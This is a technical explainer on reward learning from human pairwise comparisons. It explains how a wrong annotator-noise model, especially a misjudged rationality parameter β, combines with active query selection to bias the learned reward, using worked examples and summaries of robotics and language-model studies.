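# Misspecified human noise models as a source of bias in actively learned rewards

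## Learning a reward from comparisons, and the noise model it needs

Learning a reward from comparisons can give a machine an objective that nobody can write down as a formula. A person, the annotator, looks at two options, such as two robot movements or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. A learning algorithm uses a number of these choices to estimate a reward function, which assigns every option a number, higher for options the annotator prefers. Engineers then train or program the machine to seek high reward. Annotators do not always answer according to their preferences, so the algorithm also needs a noise model, a formula for the probability of each answer given how much better one option is than the other. Designers usually choose this formula in advance, and a mistake in it can cause errors in the learned reward.

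Robotics researchers use the method to fit a robot's behavior to one person's preferences with a few questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), robot arms carry coffee cups, kitchen utensils and a knife past people and appliances, and participants in the user study answer ten questions per task. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers handovers at a table and a delivery robot that has to weigh path length against the type of ground, with 25 participants and six questions per task. In both systems, the algorithm chooses the questions whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most.

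Developers of language models collect comparisons on a much larger scale. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual method in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the language model to imitate answers that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of its outputs, and developers fit a separate reward model to those choices and train the language model further to produce outputs that score well on it. The practice is current. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material, and in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 Anthropic reports engaging crowd workers for "preference selection". Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once and learn from the one the user selects, according to Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning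 from Human Feedback*. Lambert adds that the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown.

### Features, queries and the reward gap

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk. Merker and colleagues describe each movement by a few features: distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays. Adding these up along movement A gives a short list of numbers, φ(A). A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the products:

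R(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + … = w·φ(A)

Learning the reward then comes down to learning the weights w.

The last step of a language reward model has the same form. The network turns a prompt and a response into a list of numeric features (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and a final layer takes their weighted sum. Liu and colleagues point out that if the features are held fixed, estimating the weights is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' lists. In practice, developers train the final layer and the rest of the network together.

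In a comparison query, a person sees options A and B and says which is better. The answer depends on the reward gap, Δ = R(A) − R(B) = w·(φ(A) − φ(B)). Adding ten points to the reward of every option leaves every gap unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of reward. Statisticians say that the level is not identifiable from this kind of data.

### The logistic choice model

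The simplest assumption would be that the annotator picks A whenever Δ is positive. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) starts from that rule before adding noise to it. Some noise is necessary, because under the strict rule a single slip would rule out the true reward for good. The standard noise model makes the better option more likely, by a degree that grows with the gap:

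P(A preferred) = σ(βΔ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply choices respond to the gap, and its inverse is the temperature. At β = 0 the annotator picks either option with equal probability, and as β grows the answers approach the strict rule. Bradley and Terry published this model for paired comparisons in 1952, and statisticians name it after them. Roboticists often call such an annotator Boltzmann-rational, after the Boltzmann distribution in physics. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the general version, in which the probability of any choice is proportional to e raised to β times its reward. With two options, this reduces to the formula above.

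| βΔ | Chance of choosing the better option | Choices of the worse option, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | (no worse option) |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 475 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 378 |
| 1 | 73% | 269 |
| 2 | 88% | 119 |
| 3 | 95% | 47 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 7 |

Each additional unit of βΔ multiplies the odds in favour of the better option by e, about 2.7. The top of the table shows near ties, queries whose gap is small relative to the annotator's noise, so the answer is close to a coin toss. At the bottom, the model assigns mistakes almost no probability.

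### One update by hand

The learner updates its estimate after each answer using Bayes' rule. A candidate reward's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the answer under that reward. In the coffee robot example, the learner considers two candidate rewards. "Person-first" puts weight 1 on distance from the person and 0 on distance from the laptop, and "laptop-first" does the reverse. Movement A stays 2 units farther from the person than movement B but 1 unit closer to the laptop, so the gap is +2 under person-first and −1 under laptop-first. The learner starts with a probability of 50% for each reward and uses β̂ = 1, where β̂ is the value it assumes for the annotator's real β.

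The annotator picks A. That answer has probability 0.88 under person-first. Under laptop-first A is the worse option at a gap of 1, so the probability is 0.27. Hence

P(person-first | A) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77

Now the learner repeats the question and the annotator picks B. Person-first drops to 35%, lower than where it began, because picking B would be a bigger mistake under person-first than picking A was under laptop-first. With β̂ = 3, the same two answers would have taken person-first from 50% to 95% and then down to 5%. Raising the assumed sharpness alone turns a mild lean towards laptop-first into near certainty.

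The learner's posterior is its probability distribution over rewards, given the answers so far. Real systems define it over all possible weight vectors and approximate it with random samples, which Tung and colleagues draw with a Metropolis algorithm. The arithmetic for each sample is the same as here.

### Why β and the size of the rewards cannot be told apart

Doubling every reward weight and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. For example, an annotator with β = 1 who faces a reward gap of 2 picks the better option 88% of the time, and so does an annotator with β = 2 who faces a gap of 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which infers from a user's choices how a language model should trade off several qualities, uses the temperature τ to show that (w, τ) and (cw, cτ) predict identical choices for every positive c. Comparisons from one annotator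 therefore cannot distinguish a less noisy annotator from larger rewards, unless something besides the choices fixes the scale. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) derives the same ambiguity for players in competitive games, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) treats rescaling the reward and changing the temperature as one operation.

So designers fix the scale by convention. Many set β̂ to 1, the default against which *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compares its alternatives. Others fix the length of the weight vector w or, like Shen and colleagues, make the weights sum to 1 and estimate the temperature from the answers. The convention is harmless for picking the best option, since w and 2w rank all options the same way.

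Restricting both β̂ and the length of w can leave the model unable to describe a decisive annotator. Tung and colleagues leave β out of their formula, which amounts to setting β̂ = 1, and also limit the length of w to at most 1 "for uniqueness". But β̂ = 1 already fixes the scale, so the limit only adds a ceiling on how decisive the modelled annotator can be. Whether real annotators hit that ceiling depends on how far apart the two options' features are. Shen and colleagues work out the ceiling for their own set-up, where no gap can exceed 1. If they had fixed the temperature at 1, their model could never have put the chance of any choice above 73%, however obvious the choice. Such a model could not describe an annotator who picks the better text 95 times in 100.

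### How real answers depart from the curve

An annotator's β may differ from the assumed value, or vary between people and between questions. Learners usually treat it as a single constant, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Some answers are lapses, where the annotator is tired or hits the wrong key and the answer has nothing to do with the gap. An offset pushes choices towards one option for a reason that is not part of the reward, such as its length or its opening words, both of which Lambert lists among the common biases in preference data. The link function, which turns gaps into probabilities, may not be logistic. The annotator may also perceive no difference when the gap is below some indifference threshold δ. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) provides an "About Equal" answer for this case, but in *PAWS* (2026)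 ten people compared pairs of robot videos and had to choose one each time.

A few kinds of preferences fit no reward function, whatever the noise model. *Lecture 8*, from the slides that accompany Lambert's book, mentions preferences that drift during labelling and cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

### Noise and errors in the noise model

A noise model is misspecified when no setting of its free parameters matches how the annotator really answers, so misspecification depends on which parameters are free. A learner that fixes β̂ = 1 but not the length of w can match an annotator with β = 3 exactly by making the weights three times as long. If the length of w is also fixed, the same learner is misspecified.

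Freedman and colleagues use "misspecification" more broadly, for any mismatch between the real human and the robot's assumptions about the human, and they expect every human model to be at least somewhat misspecified. They study mistakes about which options a person considered. For example, if a shopper buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap packet, a robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they prefer to pay more. In simulations on small grid worlds, the median loss was zero for all five classes of error they tried. In one class, though, the average loss was large, because the robot could update towards the opposite of the true reward.

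Choices are noisy even when the noise model is correct, but more data averages this noise out. At βΔ = 1, an annotator who follows the logistic model exactly still picks the worse option 27 times in 100 on average. The share of better choices typically differs from 73% by about four percentage points over 100 repetitions, and by less than half a point over 10,000.

Collecting more comparisons does not correct an error in the noise model. Suppose an annotator with β = 1 compares two answers of equal quality, one longer than the other, and has an offset of 0.5 towards length. The longer answer wins 62% of the time. A learner whose noise model has no offset can only explain this rate by a reward gap of 0.5 in favour of the longer answer. After twenty comparisons the posterior is still wide enough to include the true gap of zero, but after two thousand it is concentrated around 0.5 and nearly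 excludes zero.

Horter and colleagues make the same distinction between random noise and systematic bias, and cite a 1983 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Most judged it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Polling more people would not remove the error, because most of them would make it too.

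Shen and colleagues prove what a learner converges to in such a case. As comparisons accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a single best-fitting combination of weights and temperature, the one whose predicted choice probabilities are closest, on average over the questions, to the real ones. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. This combination is the true one if the noise model is right, but otherwise it depends on which questions the learner asked. A learner that asked only about pairs of equal length would recover the right reward because the offset doesn't affect those comparisons, while one that asked only about pairs of unequal length would include the offset in its reward estimate. The proof assumes that the comparisons are independent draws from a fixed pool, which stops being true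 once the learner chooses questions based on earlier answers.

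## Why question selection moves towards near ties

A learner that chooses its own questions draws up a list of candidate pairs, scores each pair using the current posterior, shows the annotator the highest-scoring pair, updates on the answer and repeats. Finding the best sequence of questions in advance is computationally intractable in general, so most systems look only one question ahead. Many of the scores in use, including the one roboticists adopted to ask easier questions, are high for pairs whose predicted rewards are close.

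### Volume removal

In a Bayesian update, the learner multiplies the old probability of each candidate reward by the probability of the human's answer under that reward. These products sum to less than 1 until the learner rescales them. The shortfall is the "volume" that the answer removes, and volume removal selects the query with the largest expected shortfall.

Let p̄ be the probability that the annotator picks A, averaged over the posterior. If the annotator picks A, the sum falls to p̄, so the answer removes 1 − p̄. If the annotator picks B, it removes p̄. The expected volume removed is

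p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

This is largest, at ½, when p̄ = ½, so the learner looks for questions where it expects either answer with equal probability.

*Asking Easy Questions* proves that this score is flawed. Suppose both options are the same movement. The reward gap is then zero under every candidate reward, so each answer always has a probability of ½ and the expected volume removed is ½, the highest possible score. But the answer provides no information about the reward, because it halves the probability of every candidate and the rescaling doubles them all again.

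Volume removal had still worked well in practice. According to the paper, this was because the search for the best query usually got stuck at some other, more useful pair. Options that are not identical can still be too close for a person to judge. For example, if a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

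### Information gain

The paper's alternative was information gain, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the reward. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The gain splits into two parts:

gain = H(answer) − average over rewards of H(answer, given the reward)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the annotator will pick. The second is the annotator's own uncertainty, meaning the randomness that would remain if the learner knew the true reward. A good question has an answer that the learner cannot predict but the annotator can give confidently.

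The table gives both scores for the coffee robot, with person-first and laptop-first equally probable and β̂ = 1. Only the pair of movements A and B appeared earlier.

| Query | Gap if person-first | Gap if laptop-first | Volume removed | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Annotator's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same movement twice | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
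| A or B | +2 | −1 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| C or D | +3 | −3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| E or F | +3 | +3 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

Volume removal ranks the question about the identical movements above the useful question about A and B. Information gain gives the identical movements zero, the lowest possible score, and ranks the question about C and D first. The predicted gap between C and D is zero when averaged over the two candidate rewards, but an annotator whose preferences match either reward would find the choice easy.

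The learner cannot observe how hard a question is for a person, so it computes the annotator's uncertainty entirely from the noise model, using β̂ and the logistic curve. The paper acknowledges that its approach is "limited by the accuracy of this model".

### The approximation for small uncertainty

After several answers, the rewards that remain plausible resemble each other, and a short formula approximates the gain. Let m and s² be the posterior mean and variance of the gap, and let p = σ(β̂m) be the predicted probability that the annotator picks A.

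1. The probability of picking A differs a little from one plausible reward to another. The slope of the logistic curve at m is β̂p(1 − p), so the variance of that probability is about β̂²s²p²(1 − p)².
2. The gain is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the entropies. For a curve that bends downwards, this difference is about half the curvature times the variance. With natural logarithms, the curvature of the entropy at p is 1/(p(1 − p)) in size.
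3. Multiplying the two gives

gain ≈ ½β̂²s²p(1 − p)

The result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the gap is equally likely to be +0.2 or −0.2 and β̂ = 1, both the formula and the exact calculation give 0.0050 nats. The formula is inaccurate when uncertainty is large. For C and D it gives 1.13 nats, but a choice between two options can give at most 0.69 nats of information.

The variance s² grows with the square of the difference in features, and fastest for features whose weights are still uncertain. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at ¼ when the predicted reward gap is zero. The highest score therefore goes to pairs of options that differ greatly in their features but have equal predicted rewards.

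Suppose there are two features and β̂ = 1. The learner estimates each weight at 1, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.1. Option A has 3 more units of the first feature than option B and 3 fewer of the second. The predicted gap is zero and the gain is about 0.0225 nats. If the differences shrink to +0.1 and −0.1, the predicted gap is still zero but the gain is 900 times smaller. If A instead has 3 more units of both features, then compared with the first case s² is the same, but the predicted gap is 6 and the gain is about 100 times smaller.

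The formula uses the assumed β̂, not the annotator's real β, so β̂ determines how close to zero a predicted gap must be for a pair to be preferred. The factor p(1 − p) falls to half its peak when p reaches about 85%, at a predicted gap of about 1.76/β̂. With β̂ = 1, the preferred band runs from −1.76 to +1.76. With β̂ = 3 it narrows to ±0.59, and with β̂ = 0.3 it widens to ±5.9. A pair at the edge of the band can still score as high as a predicted tie if its s² is twice as large.

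### Predicted ties and true ties

A predicted tie may not be a true tie. Early in learning, when the standard deviation of each weight is 1, the annotator's real weights could easily be 2 and 0. For the earlier pair of options, which differ by +3 and −3, the true gap would then be 6, and an annotator with β = 1 would pick the better option more than 99% of the time. Once the standard deviation has fallen to 0.1, plausible real weights are 1.1 and 0.9. The true gap would then be only 0.6, and the same annotator would pick the better option 65% of the time.

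So the same rule selects easy questions early and hard ones later. As the posterior narrows, the predicted gaps approach the true gaps, so the predicted ties that the learner selects become true near ties. A later section covers how this affects a learner with a wrong noise model.

Near-identical options are a separate case because they are near ties at every stage of learning. Two options that differ by +0.1 on one feature and −0.1 on another are nearly tied under any plausible weights, so the annotator's choice between them carries almost no information about the reward. The exception is when the annotator cares about something outside the feature list, because options with nearly the same listed features can then seem very different to the annotator.

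### The experiments of 2019

*Asking Easy Questions* compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car on a highway, a machine that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each task, the experimenters drew 100 random reward functions, simulated an annotator for each, and let the learner choose from 500,000 randomly generated queries. With information gain, the estimated weights approached the true ones faster on all four tasks. Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, and slightly fewer than random queries. The reduction was greatest in the early queries, as one would expect if predicted ties become true ties only later.

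Each person then answered 30 questions, half selected by each method and shuffled together. Fifteen people used the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 used a real Fetch robot. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart with information gain, and they preferred the movement optimized for the reward learned through it.

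The simulations provide little evidence about the effects of a wrong noise model, since the simulated annotators answered according to the formula that the learner assumed. The user study involves real choices, but its samples are small and it compares against volume removal, a rule whose highest-scoring query is useless. The 2019 paper also argued that choosing one question at a time produces a sequence nearly as informative as the best possible one. The longer version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), withdraws this guarantee because information gain lacks adaptive submodularity, a mathematical property that the argument needs.

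### Uncertainty sampling and D-optimal design

The simplest selection rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pair whose predicted probability is closest to ½, which is the pair with the smallest predicted gap. It is also called margin or entropy sampling, because all three rules pick the same pair when there are only two options. The score leaves out s², so near-identical options can rank at the top.

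*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) simulates a case where favouring near ties slows learning. The simulation used 100 pairs of options with 15 features. Sixty pairs had large reward gaps. The other 40 had small reward gaps and small feature differences that all shared one component apart from the reward direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on those 40 pairs and learned little about the remaining directions. After 20,000 answers, it had determined which option was preferred in far fewer pairs than the other methods had.

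D-optimal design comes from the statistics of planned experiments. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which records how precisely the data determine the weights. If x is the difference between two options' features, one comparison adds

β̂²p(1 − p)xxᵀ

to the matrix. The rule selects the comparisons that make the determinant of the matrix as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible in volume. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the last layer of a language reward model. They compare the p(1 − p) factor to chess: a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

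D-optimal design and information gain select nearly the same questions once the posterior is narrow. If the posterior is Gaussian, one more comparison multiplies the determinant of its precision matrix by 1 + β̂²s²p(1 − p). The posterior's entropy falls by half the logarithm of this factor. When β̂²s²p(1 − p) is small, that is approximately ½β̂²s²p(1 − p), the same as before.

### Rules in use for language models

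According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), uncertainty sampling is common for language reward models, and newer methods are starting to use Fisher information. Shen, Sun and Ton tested eight selection rules on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using existing reward models instead of people to answer the questions. D-optimal design and a variant that takes earlier data into account performed best. All the rules performed better when the learner could compare responses to different prompts, and uncertainty sampling improved most. One possible reason is that such pairs can differ in many features while their predicted rewards match.

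Zhao and Jun deliberately select near ties because the preferred option in these pairs is still in doubt. Their rule scores each pair by the width of the confidence interval around its gap minus the size of the predicted gap. In an idealized case with d independent gaps, one of size ε and the rest of size 1, a rule that uses only the width keeps selecting every pair until the smallest gap is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² answers. Their rule drops each pair once the sign of its gap is clear, and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² answers. On a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, their rule predicted held-out choices better than five alternatives.

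Some current rules do not seek near ties. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs by how far they differ from the data already collected, measured through the gradients of the language model being trained, and its score has no p(1 − p) factor. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) mainly sends the annotator reasoning problems on which the model's repeated attempts disagree most about the final answer. This disagreement reflects uncertainty about the problem, not a small gap between two particular responses.

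| Rule | Score for a pair | Effect on predicted ties |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Smallest predicted gap | Selects them, even if the options are nearly identical |
| Information gain and D-optimal design (narrow posterior) | s²p(1 − p) | Favours them if the options differ in uncertain features |
| Interval width minus gap | Confidence width minus the size of the predicted gap | Favours them if the gap is uncertain |
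| Width or novelty alone | Distance from data already collected | Neither favours nor avoids them |
| Maximum difference | Largest predicted gap | Avoids them |

The strongest evidence against near ties comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models, selected one pair, and had another language model judge it. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting comparisons. Two rules that select pairs with large predicted gaps raised its mean score on four benchmarks by 0.127 and 0.120, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. InfoMax, which selects the pair with the widest range of plausible choice probabilities and so tends to select uncertain near ties, raised it by only 0.016. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that large gaps give a less noisy training signal.

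When they instead trained a separate reward model on the same data, InfoMax gained 0.297 and random pairs 0.278, a difference just under the 0.02 they treat as significant. One of the large-gap rules still did best, with 0.339. Near ties were therefore a poor choice for fine-tuning, but not clearly worse than random pairs for learning a reward.

Choosing pairs with large gaps does not always help either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that picks the prompts where the model's responses are least predictable and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. The rule had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random and took about 20 times as long per round. All the candidate responses came from the model in training, so they may have differed less than responses drawn from 30 models would.

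## Assuming the wrong rationality temperature

Designers seldom measure β̂, even though the update after each answer and most of the scores for choosing the next question depend on it. Whether a wrong β̂ does harm depends on what else fixes the scale of the reward.

### When the reward simply rescales

If the weights can take any size, an error in β̂ changes only the scale of the estimated weights. A learner that assumes β̂ = 4 for an annotator with β = 1 settles on weights a quarter of their true size and still ranks all options correctly. If the prior is also flat over weights of every size, the whole posterior shrinks by the same factor, so the learner is as certain that one option beats another as it would be with β̂ = 1.

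*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows formally that if a learner observes a person's whole pattern of behavior instead of a few answers, the learned reward ranks all possible behaviors in the same order as the true reward, however wrong the assumed temperature. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to people whose temperature varies with the reward they hold. Few other parameters can be misspecified so safely. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts, can produce a reward that is nearly orthogonal to the true one.

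### When something else fixes the scale

Now suppose the weight vector must have length 1. The true weights are 0.71 on each of two features, and the annotator again has β = 1. In half the questions the options differ by 2 units of the first feature, and in the other half by 0.5 units of the second. With unlimited answers, a learner with β̂ = 4 settles on weights of 0.19 and 0.98. Answers about the first feature are much noisier than β̂ = 4 predicts for a weight of 0.71, so the learner lowers that weight, and the fixed length forces the other one up. A learner with β̂ = 0.25 errs in the opposite direction, with weights of 0.99 and 0.11. Both learners prefer the worse option in some trade-offs. For example, under the true weights, gaining one unit of the first feature is worth losing half a unit of the second, but the learner with β̂ = 4 rejects that exchange.

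Merker and colleagues allow weight vectors of any length up to 1, but their baseline learner's prior makes short ones improbable. The prior is uniform over all allowed vectors, and with eight features it gives lengths below 0.25 a probability of only 0.25⁸, or about 15 in a million. Ten answers are unlikely to overcome such a prior.

Their own method takes some weights from earlier demonstrations and learns the rest from comparisons. Suppose people answer those comparisons with a β one quarter of the assumed value and attend only to the features being learned. The new weights would tend to be a quarter of their correct size relative to the old ones. A robot could keep a proper distance from the laptop and still pass too close to the person. The simulations do not test this, because the simulated annotators answer with the same β that the learner assumes.

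Pooling annotators causes the same problem even when the scale is free. Suppose two features deserve equal weight. A careful annotator with β = 3 answers all the questions about one, and a hurried annotator with β = 0.5 answers all the questions about the other. A learner with a single β̂ will estimate the first weight as six times the second, however many answers it collects. In their survey, Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the reward.

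### False certainty from ten answers

A wrong β̂ can also leave the ranking intact and distort only the learner's certainty. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally probable at the start and predict gaps of +0.5 and −0.5 between A and B. The annotator has β = 1 and picks A in six of ten repetitions. Each A multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward by e^(0.5β̂), and each B divides them by the same amount, so only the lead of two answers counts:

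odds = e^(0.5β̂ × (6 − 4)) = e^β̂

The odds are 2.7 to 1 (73% certainty) when β̂ = 1 and 55 to 1 (98%) when β̂ = 4.

Both learners favour the same reward, but with different certainty. This difference matters if the system acts on its certainty, for instance by stopping its questions once it reaches 95%. An annotator with β = 1 chooses the wrong option in a majority of ten answers about 13% of the time. When that happens, the learner with β̂ = 4 is at least 98% certain of the wrong reward.

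### Why overestimating β costs more

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* is the main study of this parameter. It advises designers who cannot estimate β accurately to "err on the side of underestimation", and supports the advice with three propositions:

1. If the human never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for every β̂, meaning that no other reward makes the answers more probable.
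2. The learner becomes more confident as β̂ increases. At β̂ = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and as β̂ grows without limit, the posterior rules out every reward under which the human's choice was not the best one.
3. If the human makes a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward falls exponentially as β̂ increases. For a comparison with gap Δ, it is at most e^(−β̂Δ).

The first proposition is too strong, because its proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. For example, suppose all rewards have length 1 and a question concerns a single feature. A reward with all its weight on that feature then makes the correct answer more probable than a more balanced true reward does. A weaker statement holds for comparisons. A perfect annotator's answer always has a probability of at least ½ under the true reward, so it never favours a reward that predicts the opposite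 answer over the true reward. The second proposition is guaranteed to hold only at its two extremes, because two rewards that both predict the human's choice become equally probable again as β̂ grows.

The third proposition accounts for most of the asymmetry. The table shows how much one answer adds, on average, to the log odds in favour of the true reward over a rival that assigns both options the same reward and so gives each answer a probability of ½. It assumes an annotator with β = 1 and a true gap of 1.

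| β̂ | Average change per answer (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | +0.08 |
| 1 | +0.11 |
| 2 | +0.03 |
| 4 | −0.40 |

A correct answer can favour the true reward over this rival by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because no probability exceeds 1. The penalty for a mistake has no such limit and grows by one nat with each unit of β̂Δ. Underestimating β therefore slows learning but leaves the true reward ahead, while a β̂ above about 2.2 puts the rival ahead. After 20 answers at β̂ = 4, the typical odds are about 3,000 to 1 against the true reward.

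*I Know What You Meant* (2020) proves a similar asymmetry for a different assumption, about which movements a person can demonstrate. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's abilities learns the wrong reward, and one that underestimates them learns nothing.

### The gridworld experiments

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* ran its experiments on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors, with a goal in one corner. A reward function assigns a value to each color. To compute the posterior exactly, the researchers used a discrete set of 1,000 candidate reward vectors, each scaled to length 1. Because that length is fixed, the results cover the case in which the reward cannot rescale to compensate for a wrong β̂.

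The learner received one of three kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, the human steers through the grid; in a comparison, they choose between two paths; and in an emergency stop, they pick when the robot should halt along its planned path.

In an initial calibration phase, the experimenters gave the simulated human four known reward functions in turn and collected five pieces of feedback on each. Because the reward was known, β was the only unknown in the choice formula, and the learner set β̂ to the value that made the 20 responses most probable. Without known rewards, β is not identifiable, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes. The average error in β̂ was between 0.05 and 0.06 for all three kinds of feedback.

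The learner then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 means behavior as good as the true reward would produce and 1 means behavior no better than random. They compared learners that used the fitted β̂, a default of 1, and the true β. When the human was much noisier than the default implied, the learner using β̂ had clearly lower regret than the one using the default and nearly matched the one using the true β. When the human was less noisy than the default implied, all three did about equally well.

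Underestimating β did worsen results on a second measure, the squared error of the weights. The researchers attribute this to the fact that different weights can lead to the same behavior. The fixed length may also contribute, since a low β̂ can distort the balance between features, as in the two-feature example. Such an error doesn't affect behavior as long as the best path stays the same, but it could matter in a new environment with different trade-offs.

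### Systematic biases and real users

The researchers also simulated people who make systematic errors. A myopic person underweights later rewards, an "extremal" person focuses mainly on the most intense moments, and an optimistic person overestimates the probability of good outcomes. In demonstrations, fitting β̂ reduced regret for the myopic and extremal biases but not for optimism. With the myopic and extremal biases combined, average regret was 0.37 for the default, 0.11 for the fitted value and 0.05 for a learner that knew the biases exactly. On myopic demonstrations, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought performance closer to that of the fitted learner, and raising it to 5 made performance worse, so the asymmetry held for at least one systematic bias.

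Fitting β̂ works here by making the learner give less weight to distorted behavior, but it cannot correct the distortion. It failed where all candidate rewards explained the biased behavior about equally well, which sometimes happened even when the logistic model fitted that behavior closely.

In a user study, seven people then gave five demonstrations and answered five comparisons for each of five reward functions shown on the screen. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps per second and having the piece keep sliding if the player pressed nothing. They fitted β̂ on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. Compared with the default of 1, the fitted value improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The clearest gain came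 when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001).

These results are encouraging, but the 35 trials come from only seven people, who pursued rewards they could read on the screen. People answering about their own preferences may be noisier, and a β̂ fitted on an assigned reward might not apply to them.

### Which type of feedback to ask for

The most informative type of feedback depends on β, even if the human is equally rational when giving each type. In the gridworld, demonstrations provided the most information at high β and comparisons did at low β. A demonstrator chooses among many paths, most of which may reveal little about the reward, and a noisy demonstrator often takes one of those. In a comparison, the learner can instead offer two paths that would distinguish between the candidate rewards.

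A learner with the wrong β̂ may therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback and misread the response. The researchers separated these effects by giving the learner the correct β only for selecting the feedback type or only for interpreting the feedback. In one simulation, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, and the default was 1 for all three. The correct values mattered more for selection, because they led the learner to ask for comparisons. In another simulation, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the default was 10. The learner mostly asked for demonstrations either way, so the correct values mattered more for interpretation.

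### What caution costs

A low β̂ makes the learner ask extra questions. In the earlier example, the two candidate rewards have gaps of +0.5 and −0.5, and the annotator has β = 1. Suppose the learner stops as soon as it is 95% certain, which happens when one option's lead over the other is large enough.

| β̂ | Lead needed | Average number of questions | Stops at the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
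| 4 | 2 | 4 | 73% |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 82% |
| 1 | 6 | 22 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 49 | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | 24 | 98 | over 99.99% |

Setting β̂ to half its true value roughly doubles the number of questions and gives more certainty than the designer asked for. At β̂ = 0.25, the ten questions that Merker and colleagues ask per task would be far too few, because even ten identical answers would bring the learner to only 78% confidence.

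*Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) analyses a related form of caution, in which the learner raises each likelihood to a power α below 1. In its worked case, the posterior concentrates at a rate set by √(1 + αt) after t observations, so α = ¼ takes about four times as many observations as α = 1 to reach the same certainty. Lowering β̂ can increase the number of observations more steeply, because for near ties the learner treats each answer as adding precision proportional to β̂². If the reward length is fixed and the learner waits for the posterior to reach a given width, halving β̂ therefore quadruples the number of questions.

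Small errors also did little harm in recent experiments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) made simulated annotators noisier than the standard model. Raising their temperature from 1 to 1.1 changed nothing, but doubling it, which lowers a 90% chance of a correct answer to 75%, worsened the result. Noisier answers would also have hurt a learner with the right β̂, so these experiments do not isolate the harm from overestimating β.

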